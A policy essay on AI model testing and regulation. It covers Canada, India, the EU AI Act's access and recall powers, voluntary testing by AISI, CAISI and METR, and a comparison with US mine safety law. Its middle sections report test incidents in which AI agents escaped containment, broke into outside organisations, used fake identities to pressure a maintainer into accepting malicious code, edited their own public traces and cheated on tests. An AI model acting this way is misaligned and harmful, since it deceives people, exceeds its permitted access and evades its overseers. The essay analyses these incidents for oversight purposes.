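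A House of Commons committee was still working on the bill when Trudeau announced on 6 January 2025 that he would resign and that Parliament was prorogued. The bill died because prorogation ends a parliamentary session and, with it, any government bill that has not passed. The political crisis was unrelated to AI, but a less contested bill might have passed in the preceding two and a half years.

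Champagne had launched the Canadian AI Safety Institute eight weeks earlier, with C$50 million over five years. It sits inside his former department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, and has no statute of its own or power to access models. Much of its research runs through the National Research Council and CIFAR, a research organisation that funds university scientists. Like its Australian counterpart, it takes part in joint tests with other countries' institutes. The 2026 agreement with Australia makes the two institutes partners, but neither has a legal right to examine models that it could share with the other.

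When Champagne opened the institute, his bill was still before Parliament, so he was offering the institute alongside a law and did not conflate the two. If the bill had passed, the minister could have used its powers and drawn on the institute's expertise.

Mark Carney's government, which won the election of April 2025, chose not to revive the bill. In June of that year Evan Solomon, Canada's first minister for AI, said the country would move away from "over-indexing on warnings and regulation" so that the economy could benefit. He said he would concentrate on privacy and data protection, and would not bring back the old act in full. Solomon argued for lighter regulation but did not claim that the institute had made a law unnecessary, so his argument does not meet the test for conflation either.

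### India

India reached a similar arrangement without first proposing an AI law of this kind and failing to pass it. In January 2025 the government announced an AI safety institute organised as a network of universities and other research bodies. The electronics and information technology ministry's *India AI Governance Guidelines*, published that November, separated testing from regulation. The institute would do technical work such as research, testing, risk assessment and help with standards, while a governance group would coordinate policy and existing regulators would enforce the law in their own sectors. The guidelines concluded that current laws could handle many AI risks and that India did not yet need a separate statute, though they left room for amendments where gaps appeared. The preference for an institute over a new statute therefore extends beyond Britain and its closest allies.

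## The European Union: a regulator that can test and restrict models

The European Union has passed the kind of law that Britain, Australia and Canada postponed or dropped. Its AI Act of 2024 imposes duties on the developers, or "providers", of general-purpose models. The AI Office both tests the models and enforces the duties. It is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, which takes the most important decisions in its own name.

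Every provider of a general-purpose model has to document it, publish a summary of its training data and have a policy on copyright. Providers of the most advanced models must also deal with "systemic risks", meaning risks of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* gives cyber attacks, biological weapons and loss of control as examples. These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine providers until 2 August 2026, as Tech Policy Press reported. Models that were on the market before August 2025 fall under the Act only from August 2027, according to the European Commission.

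### What the Commission can demand

Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission request the documents a provider must keep and any other information needed to judge whether the provider is complying. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of its request, set a deadline and mention the fines for false or incomplete answers.

Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself, after consulting a board of representatives from the member states. The office can do this only if the provider's information was not enough to judge compliance or if it is investigating a systemic risk.

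Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which the Commission adopted in July, testers can ask for access to the source code, the weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model, up to the level of access the provider's own employees have. The provider must remove restrictions that would seriously hamper the test, which should help testers get a version of the model that does not refuse requests. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logs that would show what the testers did.

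Under *Article 93*, the Commission can request three kinds of measure:

- It can ask a provider to meet its basic duties, such as documentation.
- It can ask for measures to reduce a systemic risk, but only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern".
- It can ask the provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

Oddly, the article sets a stricter explicit condition for reducing a risk than for a recall, which only has to be "necessary and appropriate". A court would probably still want strong evidence before upholding a recall.

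These are requests in name only, because *Article 101* lets the Commission fine a provider that ignores them. It can also fine a provider for breaking the Act's rules, withholding information or refusing access to a model. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Commission must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, 3% would be more than €9 billion, according to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

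### From a safety concern to a restriction

Suppose a Californian company sells a model in the EU, and researchers find signs that it can break into hospital networks. The case might go as follows:

1. The scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office, sends the office a formal alert.
2. The office may begin with an informal exchange, which the Act calls a structured dialogue. The Commission then sends a request for information. The company can ask for more time if it gives reasons.
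3. The answers leave the danger unclear, so the office consults the member states' board and decides to evaluate the model. The Commission demands access and appoints outside experts. The company can object that an expert is not independent, but it still has to provide access.
4. The experts get round the safeguards, and the model completes an attack on a practice network. The Commission asks for stronger safeguards. If the company offers suitable commitments, the Commission can make them binding and close the case.
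5. The company refuses, so the Commission asks it to stop offering the model in the EU. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* shows that the company has the procedural rights of EU product law, which normally include at least ten working days to comment first. It can then challenge the decision in the EU's courts, but suing does not automatically suspend it.
6. If the company keeps selling the model, the Commission opens proceedings for a fine. It sends its preliminary findings and allows at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

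No other institution has to approve the restriction, though the courts can overturn it. The whole process could take many months.

Under its July regulation, the Commission can respond to an urgent risk of serious damage by ordering interim measures before it opens proceedings for a fine. These can include keeping a model off the market. The Commission must first make a prima facie finding that the provider has broken the Act, based on evidence that appears sufficient at first sight. This power is the nearest European equivalent to the American export-control order against Claude Fable 5, with the advantage that developers can read the conditions in advance.

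But the interim power may be open to challenge. The Act authorised the Commission to write "detailed arrangements" for evaluations and fines, and a provider could argue that a power to ban models goes beyond that. Article 101 also does not list defying an interim order as a ground for a fine, although the Commission could still fine the provider for the underlying breach.

### No approval before release

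A provider does not need the European Commission's approval to release a model in the EU. But according to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider developing a model with systemic risk must notify the Commission and take steps to make the model safe.

Many large developers, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have also signed a code of practice that explains how to comply. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, notes that signatories promise to go ahead with a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. The company makes that judgement first, as it does under the Seoul commitments, but in the EU the Commission can later investigate the judgement and penalise the company.

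Under interim measures that took effect in August 2023, China requires companies to carry out a security assessment and register their algorithm before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. In practice, the internet regulator can hold back a chatbot until it is satisfied, a power the EU has only in urgent cases. The Chinese assessment focuses on a model's output, including whether it conflicts with "core socialist values", so passing it is weak evidence that a model cannot help with a cyber attack. The measures exempt models that a company develops but does not offer to the public. Chinese developers have produced some of the strongest open models despite these rules, so a check before release doesn't necessarily stop a country's developers from competing.

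### Whether the office can use its powers

The EU has come closer to legislating first and building expertise later, the reverse of the British order. In May 2026 Christoph described the AI Office as significantly under-resourced and said the unit overseeing models with systemic risk was small. He cited a report in which Pour Demain, a policy organisation, recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. AISI, which has no companies to regulate, already has well over half that many technical staff.

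A package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus was also set to increase the office's workload by making it the sole supervisor of AI systems whose provider had also built the underlying model, and of AI in the largest online platforms. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, said the office had the powers it needed, but the Commission had to give it the political backing, money and expertise to act immediately.

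Outside evaluators can fill some of the gap. The Commission can appoint members of the scientific panel directly, or choose other experts through an open call and keep them on a standing list. It has to consider whether an expert shares owners, staff or money with a provider, or has had a contract with one in the past 12 months. These precautions are sensible, but they may rule out some of the people who know the models best, because developers also hire outside specialists to test their models. Christoph thought the pool of qualified evaluators was even thinner than the office's own staff.

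AISI examined Anthropic's Mythos 5 before its launch on 9 June 2026. The AI Office could not compel access to any model until nearly eight weeks after that launch, so until then it, like AISI, could see only what Anthropic agreed to show it. The office still has no right to test every new model routinely, because Article 92 requires a reason. A body that relies on voluntary access and is on good terms with developers may therefore continue to see some models sooner.

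### The first questions

The Commission began by sending providers requests for information about how they protect their models from attack, whether they allow independent testing and how they monitor models after release. The news service Agence Europe reported more than 30 recipients. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, confirmed the requests but did not name the recipients. She said that some developers had not received one because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them. This approach rewards openness but makes it hard for outsiders to tell which companies have faced formal questions.

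In October the Commission's AI Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had left their test environments. An OpenAI agent had broken into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained access to three outside organisations. The office sent the questions after deciding that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. The Commission's request carried the threat of a fine, unlike a request from a voluntary body.

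On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. These could open that month or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission wanted to know more about the breaches and whether they had affected any organisations based in the EU. A spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. Opening an investigation would start the process that can lead to a fine, but it would not take a model off the market. The Commission can use its other powers without opening an investigation.

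### Does the Act cover a model that is still being tested?

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the AI Act covers rogue models that escape from tests. The Act is largely a product law, and many of its duties depend on a company placing a model on the market or putting an AI system into service. Article 2, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, contains two exemptions for research. The first covers models developed and used solely for scientific research, so it is unlikely to help a company that develops models to sell. The second covers "any research, testing or development activity" before a model reaches the market or goes into service, which seems to include a test of an unreleased model during which an agent escapes.

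The second exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a trial to gather data outside a laboratory or simulation. Breaking into a real organisation seems to fall outside that definition, because neither company meant its agents to attack outside organisations.

The Commission takes a broader view. It told Soares that providers of advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model", from the start of its main training run. It takes the same position in its guidelines, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. People familiar with the planned investigations told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

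The two views conflict less over a model that is eventually sold in the EU. Once the Act applies to it, the Commission can argue that the provider should have managed its risks from the beginning, including during tests. A model that nobody ever places on the market is a harder case, because the provider can say that its duties never began.

In a memo published by Apollo Research, Pistillo argues that the Act could cover an agent that a company's engineers use every day, even before any customer has seen it. A company can put an AI system into service for its own use, and one of the Act's recitals, the explanatory passages before its articles, treats the model inside such a system as being on the market. But the Act refers to a company's own use "in the Union", which makes the argument harder to apply to OpenAI and Anthropic, since they do much of their work in California. Pistillo also accepts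 that testing before any internal deployment is probably exempt.

The dispute matters most for models that have never been on sale. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there was no clear consensus on how the office's powers apply to models still in testing. The Commission has already acted on its own interpretation in one case. It acknowledged that OpenAI had failed to submit a report the Act required about an incident in May, when models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages.

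The companies could also object to being fined for conduct that took place before the Commission had the power to impose fines. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July, when the duties were already in force but the Commission could not yet fine anyone.

In September a Commission spokesperson said that the EU had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. The Commission does hold legal powers over developers, so the spokesperson was not confusing testing with the power to regulate. But the spokesperson was too confident, because lawyers disagree about whether those powers cover the incidents that prompted the question.

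### Withheld products, cost and delay

Critics of European regulation warn that companies will keep their best products out of the EU. As mentioned earlier, companies delay or withhold releases more often in the EU than in Britain, which gives this warning some support. But the EU also has strict privacy and competition laws, so the gap alone cannot show how much the AI Act contributed. The Commission's enforcement powers are too new to explain much of the gap, though some companies may have held back releases in anticipation. In June 2026 European customers lost access to Fable because of an American order.

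Developers below the frontier also bear compliance costs. The Commission's guidelines generally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. Training a model of about one billion parameters, which is very small by 2026 standards, can take that much computation. The provider of such a model has only the basic duties, but these still require documentation and legal advice. The maximum fine is also a larger share of turnover for small companies, because €15 million is more than 3% of turnover for any company with annual sales below €500 million. The Commission must keep fines proportionate, so a small developer is unlikely to face the maximum for a minor breach.

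In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as those in recruitment, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. It linked the delay to the readiness of the technical standards that companies would need. The proposal did not change when enforcement against general-purpose models would start.

Delay can also weaken enforcement. Christoph compared the AI Office's position with the Commission's early work under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened cases against X and other large platforms soon after the rules took effect, but none led to a fine in the first year. He argued that the investigations still made platforms take the law more seriously. AI developers replace their models much faster than platforms replace their services, so at the same pace the Commission could end up ruling on a model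 that nobody uses any more.

Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that a provider could say it had shut down the model and moved on to another. He wanted the office to focus on preventing the next incident, for example by restricting a model's internet access until its provider had fixed the safety problem. If an agent escaped during a test, such a restriction would be more useful than withdrawing a product from sale, but the Commission would first have to establish that the Act applied to the test.

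## What voluntary testing has changed

The EU has had its enforcement powers for only four months, too short a time to judge their effects. Voluntary testing has run for three years, with mixed results. Testers have found serious flaws, and developers have fixed some of them, in one case within a day. But most public accounts of these successes come from organisations that want credit for them, and nobody publishes a complete list of the flaws testers reported and what happened to each one.

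### Flaws found and fixed

In 2025 CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses a browser and other software on its user's behalf. An attacker who combined them with a way of hijacking the agent's instructions could have taken control of the agent's session and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI's attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day, and both organisations described the case that September. CAISI had seen the product early but found these flaws only after its release.

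AISI worked on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse and sent the company more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. OpenAI said that some reports led to engineering fixes and others to changes in enforcement or retrained classifiers, but not how many led to each. Anthropic said that one universal bypass found by government testers led it to restructure its safeguards instead of fixing a single flaw. For most of these repairs, the developer's own account is the only public evidence.

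The totals, dozens of vulnerabilities for AISI and more than 40 evaluations for CAISI, are hard to interpret. Some of the vulnerabilities may have been trivial, and several evaluations may have covered the same model. Neither figure shows how many flaws developers fixed, or when. Anthropic, for instance, launched Fable 5 with a weakness that both it and AISI knew about.

### Measurements and warnings

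AISI had tested more than 30 models by December 2025, when it published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*. By then, models could complete about half of AISI's apprentice-level hacking tasks, up from about a tenth in early 2024. AISI's testers needed about 10 minutes to get past one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for a model released six months later. They still got past the safeguards of every system they tested.

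AISI vouches for these results, which don't depend on a developer's account of its own model. AISI can also set every company's model the same tasks, whereas a company can choose which test scores to advertise. It has published unwelcome results about the whole industry, including its finding that every frontier model it tested for cheating had cheated (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab*).

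It is harder to say that testing caused the improvement in safeguards, because developers have safety teams and their own reasons to prevent misuse. AISI's testers also change their methods as they go, which may account for some of the difference between 10 minutes and seven hours. That probably doesn't explain a fortyfold difference, so the later safeguards were very likely stronger. But how much AISI contributed can't be determined from these figures.

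Testing has also led to warnings for people who defend networks, such as the British government's advice to companies after the Fable 5 tests and the joint assessment of Kimi K3. The government and the testers confirm that they issued these warnings, but there is no public count of how many hospitals or banks acted on them.

### Access since 2024

Two complaints from 2024 are now partly out of date: that some developers kept models from AISI until release, and that testers could do little more than send prompts. Narayan reports that by July 2026 Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI were all supplying their core models early. AISI can also switch off the filters that developers use to block hacking requests, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). AISI says its collaborations also give it privileged access to how companies develop their models.

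Developers have not always kept to these arrangements. Google gave AISI access to Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing it in March 2025. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking the commitments it made in Seoul. In September 2026, American developers withheld new models from AISI for 17 days at the White House's request.

Some developers have stayed outside particular schemes. Narayan's list did not include xAI, and SecureWorld did not name Meta among CAISI's partners. Meta did join a private exercise run by METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes this pilot assessment of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. METR has no legal powers either, but it has published unusually detailed accounts of its access, which help show what testers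 in general can learn.

Testers often have little time, as AISI did when it worked on Fable's safeguards. For the successor model, Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had 10 business days of API access, though it could read the model's reasoning as well as its answers. Its assessment relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including the company's scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it.

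More time would not have solved every problem. METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the June launch, and the model solved some that no public model in METR's earlier evaluations had solved. METR could not estimate an upper limit on the model's abilities because it had run out of sufficiently difficult tasks that were ready. It still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgement partly on the mistakes it saw the model make and partly on a small amount of extra evidence from Anthropic.

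Many findings never reach the public. CAISI has published only a fraction of its evaluations. Customers learned about AISI's findings on Fable from the company selling the model. AISI and CAISI could say how many serious flaws were still unfixed when a model launched without giving attackers any details.

### Ten runs in July

In July 2026 one of AISI's own tests got out of control. AISI was comparing two practice networks, on which an agent had to solve a cybersecurity challenge such as finding protected data. It tested seven models in 122 runs. The agents had open internet access so they could download tools, and AISI had switched off the developers' filters.

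Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of the 122 runs went beyond the test and acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35 runs, and the other five models in none of their 44. Most of the actions were part of one long effort by a single agent, so these rates are a poor guide to how often the models would do this elsewhere.

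That agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. An agent also left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, with instructions for reusing its accounts. Agents in later runs found and followed them.

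The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. But AISI said that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

AISI accepted part of the blame. In some runs a faulty prompt had led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the intended limits, though agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the correct instructions. AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, and it had not built a way to monitor tests as they ran. It discovered the problem on the morning of 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier.

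AISI then investigated why Mythos 5 had acted this way by repeating the evaluation in a simulated copy of the original setting (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar problems, though less prominently.

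Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the developer argues that the model thought nothing was real, because a model that talks itself into believing a real target is simulated could do the same after release.

The incident also affected developers. At the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed AISI's incident and the company's own to weak operational security, motivated reasoning by the models, and the models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. According to *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI have both, by their own account, slowed reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward, to improve safety. AISI's test was only one of several incidents that led to these changes.

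### Who checks the tester

AISI published its account of the incident within about a week, far faster than OpenAI reported the Medicare breach to the Australian government. It now requires staff to justify giving an agent internet access, and AISI (2026) said in October that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

Still, AISI was investigating itself. It said in August that it intended to have METR carry out an independent review, and that the two were still working out the scope. Anthropic also examined the incident and published its analysis on 23 October, the same day as AISI. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome because its model had taken most of the actions. METR had staff working inside Anthropic from August, with access that the company had granted voluntarily.

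MPs can question the minister responsible for AISI, but they are poorly placed to judge whether a practice network is secure. No outside inspector appears to have the job of checking AISI's containment before a dangerous test begins. Britain inspects laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, including the government's own, and testing a hacking agent with its filters off calls for similar inspection.

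This would be more urgent if testers had a legal power of access, because they could demand unfiltered versions of many more models. The EU rule on switching off a developer's logs stops the developer from learning what the test contains, but it also removes a record that investigators would need if something went wrong.

Private testing has the same weakness. Before AISI's incident, Anthropic's models gained access to real outside systems during four hacking tests, all in environments built by one evaluation partner. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them.

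METR's work did help bring one of those four incidents to light. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. While gathering material for METR, it came across transcripts that the search had missed, and these contained the fourth. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar or greater severity. Anthropic is the only source for this account, but it gains little from admitting that its first search was incomplete.

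### What METR could conclude about Anthropic

METR's review of 20 October 2026 shows how much an evaluator can learn without testing anything. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from the company's models is low. It claims, among other things, that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe unknown misalignment (the pursuit of unintended aims) across a model's behaviour is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from several other kinds of misalignment.

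Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because its models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less weight to the safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

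The internal version included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these made METR think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. But METR could not check Anthropic's account against the underlying records, so it could not tell whether the internal version had also left something out. METR was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. The main reason for METR's agreement will no longer hold if models become capable enough to cause a catastrophe.

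Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and METR's conclusions did not change during Anthropic's checks. But if a developer vetoed a critical review, the public might never learn that the review existed.

By then another METR team had much deeper access. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

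Deeper access did not let the public see more of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers, which is a reasonable concern. But readers have to trust METR's reading of evidence that METR said had several plausible interpretations.

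METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. METR could publish that opinion but had no power to make Anthropic act on it. Anthropic sets the threshold itself and had updated it since its previous risk report.

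*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answers no, arguing that METR has too few staff, has close social ties to people at AI companies, and holds no authority over Anthropic that the company cannot revoke. The point about authority is correct, and METR has disclosed the social ties. But METR publicly contradicted Anthropic on an important question, so an unqualified "no" is too strong. METR can embarrass a developer that cares about its reputation, which gives it some influence over Anthropic but probably much less over a company that never invites it in.

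Cotra argues that the science of measuring loss-of-control risk is still too young to justify talk of "auditing." Researchers have no settled way to tell whether a model would try to undermine human control, and a developer's training may have taught the model to do well on the tests. A government inspector with full legal access would face the same difficulty.

### Access, detection and fixing

A simple model can help to compare these problems. For a serious flaw to be corrected before release because of outside testing, three things have to happen: testers must get access to the model that contains it, they must find the flaw, and the developer must fix it in time. Let *a* be the share of serious flaws that sit in models the testers can examine before release. Let *d* be the share of those flaws that the testers find, and *f* the share of the flaws they find that the developer fixes before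 release. The share of all serious flaws corrected through testing is then

$$a \times d \times f.$$

The numbers in the table are invented to show how the three shares interact. They are not estimates of how well AISI, CAISI or anyone else performs.

| Case | *a* | *d* | *f* | Corrected before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 30% |
| Access power added | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 37.5% |
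| Blocking power that secures every fix | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1 | 40% |
| Both powers | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 50% |
| Better testing, no new powers | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 45% |
| Both powers, but developers become less open | 1 | 0.3 | 1 | 30% |

With these numbers, better testing achieves more than either power alone, which supports the British government's decision to invest in expertise. Legal powers would still increase the benefit of better testing. Raising *d* from 0.5 to 0.75 adds 15 percentage points under voluntary testing and 25 when the tester has both powers, because developers then fix everything the testers find.

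The last row represents the worry that compulsion would make companies less open. A law can make a developer hand over a model, but it is harder to make its engineers volunteer where they think the weak points are. METR's assessment of Mythos 5.1 depended heavily on such information. However, Anthropic offered more access after the export-control order, which is evidence against this worry.

A government with both powers could lose some openness and still correct more than voluntary testing does. With both powers, *a* and *f* equal 1, so the share corrected is the new value of *d*. That share is higher than under voluntary testing as long as *d* stays above 0.3, so detection could fall by up to 40% before the gain disappeared. In general, the powers do more good if detection keeps more than a fraction *a* × *f* of its old value, using the values of *a* and *f* under voluntary testing. If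 cooperation is already excellent, with *a* and *f* both at 0.95, a fall in detection of just under 10% would wipe out the benefit. If both are at 0.5, detection would have to fall by 75%.

If ministers are right that cooperation works well, there is less to gain from a law, so their claim is a stronger argument against compulsion than they may realise. Critics who point to late access and unfixed flaws are arguing that *a* and *f* are low, in which case there would be much more to gain.

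The model counts every serious flaw equally, although a developer might withhold from testing the AI model it is most worried about. It also assumes that a power to block releases would get every serious flaw fixed, when some flaws may have no known remedy and a regulator might allow a release anyway. It leaves out the value of warning hospitals and banks about a flaw that nobody has fixed.

Real data could replace the invented numbers. Access is the easiest to measure. For every major release, AISI and CAISI could publish when they received the model, which version they tested and when the model went on sale. To estimate *a*, researchers would also need to know what share of serious flaws were in the models that testers saw. They could judge that roughly from flaws found after release.

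Detection is harder to measure, because nobody knows how many flaws the testers missed. One way to estimate it is to have two teams test the same model without sharing results. Suppose AISI finds 20 serious flaws and a second team finds 15, 10 of which AISI also found. This suggests that AISI detects about two-thirds of serious flaws and that the model has about 30. The estimated detection rate would be too high if both teams tended to find the same easy flaws. Developers could check for this by planting some difficult flaws in a test version and counting how many the testers found.

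For *f*, testers would need to log each serious flaw, the date they reported it and the result of a retest on the released version. The retest matters because a developer may believe it has fixed a flaw when it has blocked only one way of exploiting it. Testers could keep the details secret and publish the totals after each launch, along with any disagreement from the developer.

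## How two advisory bodies gained legal powers: American mine safety and British medicines

In the 1940s the US Bureau of Mines recorded how often companies fixed the faults its inspectors reported. AI testing bodies do not publish such a record. From 1941 the inspectors could enter coal mines without the owner's permission, but they could not order repairs. Over the next four and a half years, the industry followed about 200,000 of their recommendations, or 35%, according to the official history *One Hundred Years of Federal Mining Safety and Health Research* (Breslin, 2010).

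Two decades later, a British committee without legal powers had much more success. It reviewed new medicines before they went on sale, and their manufacturers accepted its decisions.

Both countries later turned the advice into law. Congress took almost 60 years to do so, usually acting after an explosion, while Parliament took five years, even though the voluntary scheme seemed to be working.

### A bureau with no right to inspect

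Congress extended the Bureau's role in five main steps. The laws in the table come from *Legislative History of U.S. Mine Safety and Health*, a list published by today's enforcement agency, the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA). Most of the death tolls come from Breslin's history.

| Year | Deaths beforehand | What the law provided |
|---|---|---|
| 1910 | More than 600 in explosions in December 1907, and 259 in a mine fire at Cherry, Illinois, in 1909 | Research and investigation, with no authority over mines |
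| 1941 | A series of fatal explosions in 1940 | The right to enter coal mines and publish findings |
| 1947 | 111 at Centralia, Illinois | Federal safety standards for one year, without enforcement |
| 1952 | 119 at West Frankfort, Illinois | Annual inspections of some mines, and orders to withdraw miners from imminent danger |
| 1969 | 78 at Farmington, West Virginia | Several inspections a year of every coal mine, fines for all violations and criminal penalties |

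When the Bureau opened, about 700,000 Americans worked in some 15,000 coal mines, and they died on the job at roughly twice the rate of miners in England or Prussia. The founding act, which Congress passed that May (U.S. Congress, 1910), required the Bureau to investigate mining methods, explosives and accidents and to publish reports. Section 5 denied the Bureau's staff "any right or authority in connection with the inspection or supervision of mines" in any state, which left inspection to the states.

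The Bureau was good at research. In 1911 it blew up coal dust in a leased mine near Pittsburgh to show an audience that the dust could explode without any gas. It then tested rock dusting, in which miners spread powdered stone over the coal dust to stop flames from travelling through it. By 1922 the tests had confirmed that this worked.

Mine owners were slow to adopt rock dusting. In 1930, 8.4% of underground bituminous coal mines used rock dust, and ten years later 9.1% did. Those mines produced more than half of the underground coal, so the average mine that used rock dust produced about 12 times as much coal as the average mine that did not. Large companies followed the Bureau's advice much more often than small ones.

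The Bureau could not even use publicity to pressure the rest. In 1932 its safety staff wrote 204 confidential reports on mines and other sites they had inspected with permission. They gave 84 of these to the operators and published none.

In May 1939 a senator introduced a bill to let federal inspectors into coal mines. The Senate passed it early in 1940, but it went no further than hearings in a House committee. Congress passed the bill quickly in 1941, after a year of fatal explosions that the Russell Sage Foundation examined in *Preventing Fatal Explosions in Coal Mines*. The House committee still promised that the bill was "not regulatory in any sense", according to the Senate Committee on Human Resources' review of earlier laws in its report *Federal Mine Safety and Health Act of 1977* (1977). Inspectors could now enter mines and publish their findings, and the Russell Sage Foundation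 hoped this would also raise the standard of state inspections.

Mining became safer during the advisory years. In the First World War, 3.91 miners died for every million tons of coal mined, compared with 2.04 in the Second. The Bureau deserves some of the credit, along with stricter state laws and better equipment. But more than 5,300 coal miners died between 1942 and 1945.

### Centralia, 1947

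On the afternoon of 25 March 1947, 142 men were underground at the Centralia Coal Company's No. 5 mine in Illinois. Most were waiting for a ride to the shaft while a few others lit the last explosive charges of the shift. One charge ignited coal dust, and the flame spread through four of the mine's six working sections. Burns and the force of the blast killed 65 men, and poisonous gases killed 45. Rescuers brought out eight more men, one of whom died.

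Bureau investigators found the mine "exceedingly dry and dusty", according to the summary of their report in the United States Mine Rescue Association's *Centralia No. 5 Mine Explosion*. The company knew about rock dust and had used it in the main passages, but stopped between 500 and 1,000 feet short of the coal face. It had put none in the rooms where men dug, which was where they most needed it. The explosion spread through the untreated rooms and died down when it reached the rock dust.

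Nobody in authority could claim to be surprised:

- About a year before the explosion, miners wrote to the governor of Illinois, Dwight Green, asking him to "please save our lives", as a press report in US Deadly Events' *1947 — Mar 25, blasting causes dust explosion, Centralia No. 5 Coal Mine* records. They warned specifically of a dust explosion. Green said afterwards that a committee had looked into the complaint and reported that it "sounds a good deal worse than it really is".
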